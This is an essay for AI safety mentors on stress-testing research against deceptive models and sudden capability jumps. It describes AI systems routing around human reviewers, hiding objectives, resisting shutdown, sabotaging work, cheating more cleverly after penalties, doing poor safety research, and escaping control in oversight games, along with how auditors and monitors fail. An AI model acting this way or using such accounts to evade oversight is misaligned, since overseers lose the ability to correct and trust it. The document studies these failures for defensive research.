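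In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* concluded, partly from 25 interviews with experts, that existing oversight techniques largely work well on today's systems. The same experts disagreed about whether staged tests designed to tempt a model into misbehaving provide meaningful evidence. The outlook was somewhat worse by December, when AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some were weakening faster than AISI had expected. Researchers whose project depends on reading a model's reasoning should therefore state which models they expect it to work on.

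### The argument over Hobbhahn's question

In 2022, Hobbhahn resolved to ask "how does this help with deceptive alignment?" before each new project. The resolution came from looking back over his own work, and he admitted that most of his earlier projects hadn't contributed much to an answer.

In the first title for his post, Hobbhahn told safety researchers to "focus mostly on deceptive alignment", partly because of companies' incentives. Like Wentworth, he expected companies to fix visible faults anyway, but he saw no commercial reason for them to look for a model that works well and hides its aims. He also expected progress in small steps, so an early misaligned system would be too weak to overpower anybody. He thought it could most plausibly cause a catastrophe by seeming aligned while it gathered resources.

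Wentworth replied that the advice was "actively harmful" and recommended doing the opposite. Hobbhahn had argued that deception was important, but had never compared it with the other failures Wentworth worried about, such as a fast takeoff or getting what you measure. Wentworth also noticed that the post's definition shifted from any AI that passes all the checks and is still misaligned to the much narrower case of an AI that is actively hiding something. He worried most about failures nobody had foreseen, which he was confident advanced AI would have. He thought that people who plan for one scenario produce solutions that work only in that scenario.

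He then guessed that Hobbhahn had written the post after previously thinking only about problems that trial and error could fix, and that deception was the first exception Hobbhahn had run into. Hobbhahn said this was fairly accurate. Mentors might keep that in mind, because a student who has just learned to ask whether the work would help if the model were lying could easily stop at deception too.

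A second commenter worried that people would start to equate useful safety work with work on deception, and listed things that this would leave out:

- algorithms that fail less often in general
- containment
- foundational questions about agents and rationality
- forecasting
- governance, policy and law
- near-term problems such as fairness, recommender systems and self-driving cars

Hobbhahn accepted that he had put it too strongly. He changed the title to *Why deceptive alignment matters for AGI safety* and added a note saying he didn't think other work was bad, only that people should think about how it relates to deception. He still thought forecasting was very valuable, for example, partly because it might help predict when models become deceptive.

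The wording of the two-question test avoids some of this trouble. Hobbhahn asked whether a project helps *with* deception, while the mentor asks whether it would *still* help if the model were deceptive, a much easier standard for most items on the list. A law that makes AI companies report security incidents does nothing to detect a lying model, but could be just as useful if the model were lying. Such a project also has few points to mark, because it hardly relies on a model's behaviour as evidence.

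A commenter defended Hobbhahn, putting about 60% on deception being part of the problem if things go badly. The commenter thought that researchers do better work with a concrete failure in mind, since nobody can work directly on problems they haven't imagined. Wentworth agreed about concreteness but wanted more of it. When he wrote software libraries, he used to insist on at least three intended uses, as different as possible, and he recommended the same for research.

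Another participant suggested holding some scenarios back. If a student designs a method for two kinds of failure and it also copes with a third they hadn't considered, that is better evidence for the method than if they had designed it for all three. A reviewer can do this easily by withholding one awkward case until the student has finished answering.

### Deception without deceptive parts

Some students will answer the lying question by proposing to deal with lying directly, either by training the model not to deceive or by scanning its internal computations for deceptive thoughts. Nate Soares's argument against relying on these methods is known as "deep deceptiveness".

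He imagines developers who have successfully trained an AI to drop any line of thought that leads towards misleading its operators. Later the AI is working on a difficult engineering problem, and human review keeps causing delays. The AI can't think about the delays in those terms, so it treats them as an ordinary obstacle. It tries its usual problem-solving habits, such as simplifying a problem or looking at it from another angle. Each habit proved useful on problems that had nothing to do with people. Combined, they produce a plan that gets around the reviewers, and no single step looks deceptive enough to trigger the training or a detector.

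Soares argues that developers can't remove deception as a separate component, because it can come from an AI's general ability to solve problems. If misleading the operators would help the AI reach its goals, that is a fact about the world, and a good general problem solver finds and uses such facts. Developers can't train away the habits that lead it to deception without ruining its ability to solve problems. He sees two solutions. Developers could build an AI that wouldn't gain anything by deceiving people, or they could understand its thinking well enough to notice when harmless pieces are combining in a harmful way, which he thinks takes far more understanding than people expect.

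Soares himself calls the story unlikely and too specific. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, who read a draft, wondered why the AI would find such a roundabout solution when something more mundane would do. He also pointed out that people who hope for honest AI mostly want to train it to report its own reasoning faithfully, which differs from punishing deceptive behaviour. Soares replied that faithful reporting has much the same problem, because an AI can understand its own reasoning and still not care about reporting it.

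Some evidence now supports a simpler version of the worry. Models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping, according to Paul Christiano's 2026 lectures, presented in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). This shows that penalising the visible fault can leave the cause in place, though it is still far from an AI discovering deception by accident.

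Adding a second round of training against deception, or a detector, isn't enough for the student's honesty project. The reviewer should still ask what the detector would pick up if no individual step were dishonest. A good answer about this year's chat model might not hold for its successor. In Soares's story, the AI starts out honest, and the trouble begins only once it gets better at combining what it knows.

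## Asking whether the work would help if the model suddenly became far more capable

Even if the model is honest, the student's project could stop working as the model improves, because the student designed it around what today's model can do. Asking about a "far more capable" model probably won't reveal much, since the phrase could describe anything from a chat model that knows a bit more chemistry to one that could run a chemical company. The student and the reviewer should first agree on a specific increase in capability, then check the written claim for four things that increase could break.

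### Choosing a jump

They have to decide which abilities improve, by how much, how quickly, and whether this happens before or after the company releases the model.

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, can help researchers choose how large and broad a jump to test. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) think developers could cope with sudden improvements that meet three conditions: the model doesn't go from being completely unable to do a task to doing it reliably in one step, surprises are rare enough that developers can deal with each one, and each surprise affects only one narrow ability. Under the third condition, the model's other weaknesses still limit what it can do in practice. A jump that breaks at least one of these conditions makes a good test case.

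The timing of a jump in capability matters because a company that tests its models before release has some chance of noticing a jump that has already happened. Shah and colleagues worry that someone outside the company could find a cheap way to get much more capability out of a model already in use. Users would then have access to abilities that nobody has tested for safety.

A reasonable jump for the invented honesty project might take the company's chat model, in a single release, from answering questions that any educated person could look up to answering technical questions that only a few specialists could check. The team would realise this about a month later. This jump is far short of superintelligence, but the student can say something definite about it, and the reviewer can try a bigger one afterwards.

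Yudkowsky's omnipotence test is the most extreme version of this question. Hardly any three-month project would pass it, so it's a poor place to start, but it helps with one of the checks below.

### What might stop working

People's ability to judge the model's outputs is often the first thing to fail. Suppose the company has someone check the chat model's answers before customers see them. With the student's recipe, 50 of every 1,000 answers are false, and the checker catches 90% of those and misses 5. After the jump in capability, the answers are much harder to check, and the catch rate falls to 30%. If the model still gives 50 false answers, the checker now misses 35.

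If the team counts only the errors that the checker finds, the recorded error rate falls from 4.5% to 1.5%, while the true rate stays at 5%. Anyone reading the company's records would think the new model made a third as many errors as the old one.

The student could fairly object that a more capable model should make fewer mistakes. But at a 30% catch rate, missed errors would fall back to 5 only if the model gave about 7 false answers per 1,000 instead of 50, a cut of 86%. The remaining errors would probably also be the hardest to spot.

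Another possible answer is to use an AI as the checker. Then it matters whether the checker improves along with the model. Garrabrant calls this robustness to relative scale, which Conjecture's *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022) defines as not relying on different parts of a system having matching abilities. A checker built from last year's model could fall behind. One built from the new model might keep up, but the reviewer would then have to ask the lying question about the checker too. (The 30% is a guess, which researchers can replace with a measurement by having weak supervisors check strong models.)

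A jump in capability can also break the match between the model's concepts and ours. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares quotes a toy example from Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher. In a set of labelled pictures of faces, the expression always matches a word written on the picture. A classifier could learn to detect either one, and nobody would notice which it had learned until it was given a smiling face with "SAD" written on it.

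The honesty recipe has the same ambiguity. Fine-tuning on questions with known answers might teach the model to give the true answer, or to give whatever answer the person who wrote the answer key would mark as correct. These are the same for the boiling point of ethanol, but they differ on questions that the model can answer correctly and that person would get wrong. Such questions would be much more common after a jump in the model's knowledge.

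The reviewer should then ask what the model could do after the jump that it can't do now. Yudkowsky's test is useful here, since it shows whether an AI is harmless only because it lacks knowledge and power. The student doesn't have to imagine omnipotence and can instead list things the model can't currently do, such as running programs on the company's computers, and mark any that the safety claim assumes it can't do. A recipe that reduces false answers covers a good share of the risk from a chat model, which does harm mainly through what it tells people, but a model with access to the company's systems could do a great deal of damage without saying anything false.

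Many proposals assume that all of the model's gains in capability come from training that its developers can see, which would let them measure each gain and correct the model's aims along the way. Soares contrasts this assumption with human history, in which many of our modern abilities come from culture and textbooks, not genes.

Models already gain abilities in other ways. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games that come with no instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on it from 7.8% to 38.3% with two settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. One setting preserved the model's reasoning between moves, and the other summarised old material instead of cutting it off.

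The same month, Zeng, Wang and colleagues went further in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their software has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. Existing Claude models using this software reached about 99% on the public games without retraining. The student could test the honesty recipe under a few different settings in an afternoon, and a big difference in the results would be worth knowing.

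### The sharp left turn

Mentors who ask the capability question often have a much more drastic jump in mind. Soares expects that some team will eventually build an AI whose abilities carry over so far beyond its training that it masters fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology. It could then threaten the whole world more or less single-handedly. This is the sharp left turn, and he expects the system's alignment to fail at the same moment. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

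1. Very different tasks teach a system the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because a simple logical structure underlies them all. Training on many kinds of task therefore pushes a system towards general competence.
2. Nothing comparable pushes its aims towards the ones its developers want. A system can think well in the service of almost any aim.
3. The restrictions that developers trained into the system, such as letting people shut it down, get in the way of most aims. A competent system therefore has reasons to get around them.

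He illustrates this with an imaginary company called OpenMind, which trains an AI in video games to let certain characters remove it from play and to avoid strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft. The AI also learns to answer moral questions well, and the staff conclude that alignment is easy. Then the AI suddenly becomes far more capable. Its training against wishful thinking carries over to the new situations, because judging probabilities accurately is useful for anything, but its willingness to let people shut it down does not.

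Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and they evolved hunger and a sex drive as a result. When humans became clever enough to understand this process, they did not adopt leaving more descendants as their goal, and they invented condoms. Humans also became more capable than other animals without being able to redesign their own brains, so Soares doesn't think the turn requires an AI that rewrites itself.

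One commenter on his later review questioned this comparison, pointing out that evolution shaped people's goals only indirectly. It shaped their reward circuitry and way of learning, and each person then developed goals over a lifetime of learning. Training an AI may be more like that lifetime than like evolution. If so, the condom example is much weaker evidence about what goals a trained model will have.

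The theory is also hard to test in advance. Soares expects models to do better and better on measures of alignment before the turn, so good scores don't reassure him. He admits it's inconvenient that sceptics will probably remain sceptical until it's too late. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. So might a model that passed certain capability thresholds without a turn, but he couldn't say which ones. A student therefore can't answer a mentor who holds this view by pointing to good test results, even if the model is honest.

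### Soares's verdicts

In July 2022, Soares reviewed more than a dozen research plans, asking whether each, if it succeeded, would help with the sharp left turn. His review is the fullest published example of this question in use. He wrote most of it as dialogues with imaginary versions of the researchers, and warned that he had probably misrepresented some of them.

One plan was to train AIs to be truthful, so that people could simply ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares agreed that this would be nice to have, but asked what would keep a system truthful through a sudden jump in capability. For the plan to help, truthfulness would have to be more likely to survive the jump than other desirable properties, and he had seen no argument that it was. He thought nobody knew how to build an AI that would reliably keep making diamonds after such a jump, even though "diamond" is a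 much simpler concept than "truth".

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) involves training a second system, the reporter, to report what the main AI knows. Soares saw two problems with it. The AI's new abilities might come from somewhere other than training, in which case developers couldn't easily train away the faults that came with them. The reporter might also stop understanding the AI. He compared this to scientists who scan animals' brains throughout evolution and get quite good at decoding vision, until one species suddenly invents language and abstract mathematics. A reporter that did keep up would have to be very capable itself, and developers would then need to keep it truthful through its own sharp left turn.

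Soares rated Wentworth's work on natural abstractions more highly. Wentworth's idea is that the world itself largely determines which concepts are useful, so people who understood why could recognise those concepts even in an alien mind. Soares doubts that this is true in the way the plan needs, but he still counted it as an attempt to solve the real problem because the understanding would remain useful after the AI changed its way of thinking.

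Soares thought interpretability research would solve the problem only if the tools worked on difficult concepts after the jump in capability, the AI was unusually easy to aim, and the tools gave people enough understanding to aim it. He was sceptical about all three, but strongly endorsed putting more effort into interpretability because better tools would help even if they fell well short. He expected them mostly to make some other plan work better.

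A mentor borrowing Soares's question could easily miss that he used it to work out which problem a plan addressed, and treated whether anyone should do the work as a separate matter. He even said he was glad that some people were trying to avoid the hard problem. His complaint was about the balance of the field. By his count, at least nine approaches assumed the problem away or tried to get around it, and two more might add a little safety. Only about three worked on part of it, and one or two others might help if they succeeded wildly.

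Those three all had support from MIRI, the research institute where Soares works. He said this was because MIRI funds, or offers to fund, nearly everyone whose work he thinks qualifies. That's a reasonable explanation, but it also means that one person's judgment shaped both the funding and the verdicts.

Some of the researchers felt that he had faulted them for failing at something they weren't attempting. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had worked on truthful AI, replied that the project was never meant to solve the hard part of alignment. He hoped it would make society better able to deal with hard problems, and would attract talented people who might learn something useful for alignment. He also said that he couldn't yet see the hard part clearly, and worried that working on it directly too early would produce work that missed the point. Someone who worked on ELK likewise said that it wasn't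 intended for the sharp left turn. A reviewer can avoid most of this argument by first writing down what the work is for, as the student in the invented example did.

### Is the obstacle too vague?

Paul Christiano, whose group developed ELK, had the more basic objection that Soares's account of the sharp left turn was too vague to guide research. Soares had predicted that the reporter would stop working but hadn't described what the AI would be thinking at that point or why the reporter would no longer track it.

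Christiano had considered several ways in which an AI's abilities might reach far beyond its training. It might have a causal understanding of the world that holds up in new situations, reason correctly through much longer chains of logic, or go on learning by trial and error after release. He found problems but nothing that looked fatal to his approach. He also didn't think the sharp left turn summed up a pattern anyone had observed, because existing alignment plans fail for simpler reasons that people can describe, and nobody has a set of otherwise sound plans that all fail for this one mysterious reason.

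Wentworth replied that describing the problem concretely might be the hard part, so researchers who work only on the parts they can describe might never reach the rest. Christiano answered that by "concrete" he meant examples in which a particular plan goes wrong in a particular way, not a formal or mathematical description. He compared the argument to telling a cryptographer not to bother defending against a known kind of attack because the real difficulty is that security is hard.

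Christiano's approach seems more useful for reviewing a proposal, even if Soares is right about the danger. A student who is told that the checker's catch rate might fall to 30% can look for a better checker, but can only agree or disagree with "this wouldn't survive a sharp left turn." Wentworth's point still applies, though, because even a good answer covers only the jumps in capability that someone thought to describe.

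Others in the discussion disagreed with Soares mostly about probabilities. Richard Ngo thought his own position amounted to giving Soares's view perhaps a 20% chance of being right. Rohin Shah agreed that the plans he favoured didn't really deal with the scenario, and said this was mostly because he didn't expect it to happen.

### How sudden has progress been?

Shah later became the first author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, which makes that expectation an explicit assumption called "approximate continuity". Under this assumption, general AI abilities rise fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data. If so, developers can test their methods as they go and prepare for the next few steps, without needing methods that work on arbitrarily powerful systems.

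Their evidence is reasonably good. Large jumps are rare in the history of technologies that many people were working to improve, although some matched more than a century of earlier progress. One study they cite predicted performance on broad AI benchmarks across a tenfold increase in computing power and was off by at most 20 percentage points. They found only a few tasks on which a model went straight from guessing to over 90% accuracy. Their two examples are GPT-3 on a set of maths word problems and GPT-4 on a reasoning task chosen to be hard for models. Each model used roughly ten or more times as much training computation as the one before it.

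A 20-point error matters more when a safeguard depends on a threshold, because it could be the difference between a model that usually fails at a dangerous task and one that usually succeeds. Shah and colleagues also discuss research showing that many apparent jumps in capability disappear when researchers choose a smoother measure, such as partial credit. They concede that this choice may rely on hindsight, since people usually care whether the model can do the task.

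A bigger problem is that the assumption doesn't limit how fast progress can be in calendar time. If AI systems take over AI research, progress could be smooth relative to the research effort and still be extremely fast. That would count as a capability jump in the mentor's sense, because the overseers would have no time to adjust. Shah and colleagues reply that AI would speed up the safety work too. They may be right, but only if the AI does that work properly, and OpenAI has already caught GPT-6 Astra doing poor work on safety research.

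Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark are a more recent example of how fast abilities change. When the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the benchmark in March, people could solve every game and the leading models scored below 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard setup, according to the blogger thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The Decoder and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* report the scores in between.

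| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup using the developer's own features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | All leading models tested | Under 1% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

The rise took only eight months, so a student who designed a safeguard in March on the assumption that models can't work out unfamiliar rules would have had to start again before the end of the year. But it came across successive models from two companies. It doesn't show that any single model suddenly improved, during training or afterwards, which is the case that would leave developers no chance to react. The largest step in the standard column is about 32 points, from Opus 5 to Astra, and neither model scored close to zero.

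The scoring probably exaggerates the steepness as well. For each level, ARC-AGI-3 divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the AI needed, then squares the result (The Decoder, *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*). An AI that takes five times as many actions as the person scores 4%, and one that takes twice as many scores 25%.

People could also have predicted the rise, at least by July. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, noted that GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% three months before GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. He remarked that extending the line, as AI enthusiasts like to do, would put models close to the maximum by the end of the year. That was about right, though he was extrapolating from very few points.

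Some of the gains were narrower than the scores suggest. Opus 5 did much worse on a private set of puzzle games, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. On one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way, it scored below the older Opus 4.8. This may be because Opus 5 had practised on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-3, since Anthropic developed it after that format became public.

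Fable 5.2 also improved unevenly. It scored 64.9% on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. It did slightly worse than Fable 5.1 on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark. Shah and colleagues think developers can handle surprises like a large jump in one ability, unless a safeguard relied on the model lacking that ability.

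The right-hand column of the table is arguably more worrying than the rise from March to November. Astra scored 62.7% or 98.6% at the same reasoning effort, depending on whether the software around it preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. A company could make that kind of change in an ordinary software update, without training a new model or thinking to repeat the safety tests.

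These scores are not evidence for or against the other half of Soares's claim, that alignment fails to carry over when abilities do. A reviewer who thinks that half is unlikely can still ask the student to plan for ordinary fast progress. For the honesty project, the student could limit the project's claim to the company's next two chat models and ask the team to remeasure the checker's catch rate whenever the model or the software around it changes. The team could do this by adding false answers written by specialists and counting how many the checker catches.

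## Replacing the imagined model with an experiment

Slipping false answers into the checker's queue replaces an argument about the checker with a measurement. A reviewer can ask for a similar experiment for each of the mentor's questions. For the lying question, someone trains a model to lie, and the student tries the method on that model without being told what the lie is. For the capability question, a weak model stands in for the human supervisor and a stronger model stands in for the future model. Neither experiment includes the model the mentor is worried about, but the result can surprise both the student and the reviewer, which an argument rarely does.

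### Hiding a lie from the student

In the invented honesty project, a colleague could train a copy of the company's chat model to give false answers about one subject, such as the side effects of a particular drug, when a question sounds like an ordinary customer's, but to tell the truth when it sounds like an exam question. This copy is a model organism. The colleague confirms that the training worked and gives the copy to the student without naming the subject. The student then applies the recipe, and the colleague measures how this affects the answers about the drug.

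Suppose 80% of the model's answers about the drug were false before the student's recipe. Afterwards, false answers on the 1,000 held-out questions have fallen from 20% to 5%, as the student hoped, but 78% of the answers about the drug are still false. The student would then have to give up the claim about questions nobody checks, at least for lies like this one. A fall from 80% to 10% would support the claim, but further training of any kind might weaken a planted behaviour. To check for this, the colleague should give a second copy of the model the same amount of fine-tuning on unrelated material.

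Anthropic's 2025 study *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* was a more ambitious version of this. Its researchers gave a model the objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and then trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective, according to the summary in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

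Researchers call this an auditing game. Three successes out of four is encouraging, but all four teams were looking for the same flaw in the same model. It's also hard to collect more results because people can't play again once they know the answer, and expert auditors are scarce and vary in skill, as *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

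Sheshadri and colleagues got around this by using an AI agent as the auditor, because it can start each game afresh. They took Llama 3.3 70B, a model with publicly available weights, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy. Some are easy to spot, such as constant flattery. Others appear only in certain conversations, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

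They planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it. They also used two ways of training the models not to confess, one of which explicitly penalised confessions. This gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

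| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many varied pieces of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many forced openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| A change to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

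The three best tools used a second model to write many different prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques worked no better than ordinary chat. Trying to make models more honest backfired because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered as much as the tool. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. No tool beat ordinary chat on the hardest group by more than 2.1 percentage points. With the best tool, the agent found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on the easiest group, so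 a student who tried the tool only on those models might think the problem was nearly solved.

A reviewer should therefore ask for at least two lies, planted by different methods. The student may not have to create them, because Sheshadri and colleagues released all their models. One model invents citations when asked for sources on AI safety, and another agrees with users who are wrong. Both are reasonable targets for an honesty recipe.

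But all 56 models had something to find, and the agent could make ten guesses about each, so the success rates don't show how often it would accuse a harmless model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included harmless models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, mixed them with two harmless versions, and gave a human auditor two hours to tell them apart with help from an automated agent.

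The auditor got all five right, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. Guessing by coin toss would get all five right about once in 32 attempts, so this probably wasn't luck, but the test was small. The automated agent's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had found damning transcripts from the other two, but they got lost among about 2,100 transcripts per model, many of which showed milder misbehaviour.

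This is weaker evidence on the mentor's question about lying than it might seem, because the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide. One saboteur wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, calling the models "overt" saboteurs, and propose next testing models that conceal their aims or notice when they are being tested.

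### When is a false answer a lie?

A model can give a false answer about the drug without lying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that deciding which outputs are deceptive is the main bottleneck in research on detecting deception. They study strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. To label an output as strategic deception, a researcher has to know what the model believes and what it wants, and usually knows neither.

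Some deceptive behaviour is only a reflex. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then runs out to play, may have learned only that whining opens the door. It needn't have any idea what its owner believes. Smith and colleagues think that a model researchers trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably also acting on reflex. The invented copy that gives false answers about a drug might be doing the same.

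Other examples may be role-play. MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, includes a prompt that casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding a facility under the White House. There has been a breach, and the President asks whether there has been one. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it also described its own stiff posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a novel. When Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use, the larger and newer ones mostly found them unconvincing. Gemini often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. It's unclear whether Gemini was lying or only playing the part it had been given.

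A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. They concluded that its claim to be Qwen was probably better treated as a sincere mistake. By contrast, when Gemini was playing a character from MASK, telling it to stop role-playing almost always made it drop the character.

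Experiments can help separate these cases. A researcher could see whether the dog keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical. The colleague could tell the copy that the user is a pharmacist with the drug's leaflet open. If the copy still gives the same false answer, it is probably reacting to a cue. If it changes its answer to fit what the pharmacist can check, that looks more strategic, though the result is not conclusive.

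Smith and colleagues had hoped to avoid these problems by building model organisms, but decided that they couldn't. Ordinary fine-tuning changes what a model does, but the new behavior may not involve a belief. Training on invented documents sometimes fails to implant a belief, especially an implausible one. If researchers also train the model to hide the belief, it is harder to confirm that the model acquired it.

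They also considered taking labels from the model's written reasoning. That works when a model writes that it intends to mislead someone, but it would mislabel any unwritten deception as honest. They conclude that a detector developed on simple lies might work on strategic ones, but nobody yet has the examples to show that it does.

This problem would be serious if the student were building a lie detector, because every training example would need a label for whether the model was lying. The honesty recipe can mostly avoid it, because the colleague can count false answers about the drug without deciding whether the copy intended anything.

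The student should then claim only what the colleague's counts support, which is that the recipe cut false answers on a secret subject from 80% to 10% in one model trained to give them. Even ten successful experiments of this kind wouldn't establish the much larger claim that the recipe works on deceptive models.

### Planted lies and lies that arise by themselves

Even if everyone agreed that the copy was lying, it would have learned to lie in an unusual way. Somebody chose one false behaviour and briefly trained it directly into a finished model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity. A lie that arose gradually during ordinary training could be more spread out, and so harder to find.

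Some auditing tools may also be detecting the training material. Agents with ordinary chat rarely discovered one planted behaviour, which was giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. When a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training conversations contained such users. The agent followed that clue and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the model. But a model that had worked out for itself that lying was useful might never have seen such conversations. The same worry applies to models that learned their planted behaviour from documents, where the best tool had the model continue a piece of text.

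The purpose of the lie may also differ. In the mentor's scenario, the model lies to achieve something else, so it could replace a lie that stopped working with a new one. As far as anyone knows, the copy that gives false answers about a drug has no such aim. If the recipe removes those answers, the lie is gone, but a model with its own aim might look just as honest afterwards and still have that aim.

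Some of these differences make planted lies harder to deal with. Researchers deliberately train some model organisms to withstand questioning, and a real model's first lies might be much clumsier. So a failure on a planted lie doesn't prove that the method would fail on a natural one, but the student does learn about a specific weakness, which they couldn't do with an imagined model.

### A weak model supervising a strong one

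For the capability question, researchers can't yet test how people would supervise a model far beyond them. They can make the supervisor worse instead. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI study, introduced the usual way of doing this, which has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers and record its score. This is the weak supervisor.
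2. Have the supervisor answer new questions, mistakes included, and train a large model on those answers.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done.

The result is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR, the share of the distance between the supervisor's score and the large model's best score that the large model covers despite its poor teacher. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) has the formula written out:

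PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling score − weak score)

In the honesty project, the small model would write the answer key. Suppose it gets 60% of the test questions right. The company's chat model gets 90% after training on a correct key and 78% after training on the small model's key. The PGR is then (78 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.6. A PGR of 0 would mean the chat model scored no better than the small model, and a PGR of 1 would mean the small model's mistakes hadn't lowered the chat model's score.

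The student can then vary the gap by repeating this with several small models that have different scores. But the PGR becomes unreliable when the gap is narrow. With a supervisor at 85% and a ceiling of 90%, a score of 88% also gives a PGR of 0.6. On 1,000 questions, chance alone can easily move a score by a point, which would move the PGR by 0.2.

A more basic limitation is that step 3 requires correct answers, so researchers can calculate a PGR only for practice problems, meaning questions that somebody can already answer.

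### What happens as the gap grows

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family that differed in training compute by up to seven orders of magnitude. The large models nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but the size of the compute gap affected the three kinds of task quite differently.

| Task | Typical PGR after simple training | Effect of using a larger student |
|---|---|---|
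| 22 standard language tests | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% across small gaps | PGR falls |
| Predicting which chatbot replies people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | No useful improvement |

The bottom row had the worst results, and it is the most relevant to alignment because developers use predictions of this kind to train chatbots. A student who had tried only the language tests could have concluded that bigger gaps were not a concern.

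On the language tests, Burns and colleagues rewarded the large model for being confident in its own answers, even when its supervisor disagreed. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. In chess, results improved when they used a series of models, each teaching a slightly larger one. This barely helped on the language tests and didn't help with predicting preferences.

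They also listed two ways in which their experiment might be too easy. Large models may be bad at imitating a small model's mistakes but very good at imitating human ones, because they are trained on so much human writing. The large models' training data also already included examples of people doing these tasks well, and nobody can supply examples of superhuman performance in the same way.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the gap more directly. They had models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting past it, and gave each model an Elo rating, as in chess. If the Guard's rating in a game is G and Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is:

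P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard 400 points behind in a particular game therefore wins about 9% of the time. But a model's rating in one game can differ from its general ability, which Engels and colleagues took from a public ranking of chatbots. They estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points ahead in general ability, allowing for intermediate steps in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. The estimated success rates were 51.7% for judging a debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for spotting sabotaged code and 9.4% for a simulated escape from an AI company. The rates were lower for stronger systems.

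A 400-point gap could therefore mean a success rate of about a half or about a tenth, depending on the task. In the debate game, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters gained almost nothing. In the code game, extra ability helped the saboteur more than the inspector. These figures come from curves fitted to games between 2025 models, and some of the games were rather artificial. In the escape game, for example, the model narrating the story included the same scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma, in 12% of the transcripts. I would not use these percentages as a forecast, but they give the reviewer good reason to ask for a test on the project's own task.

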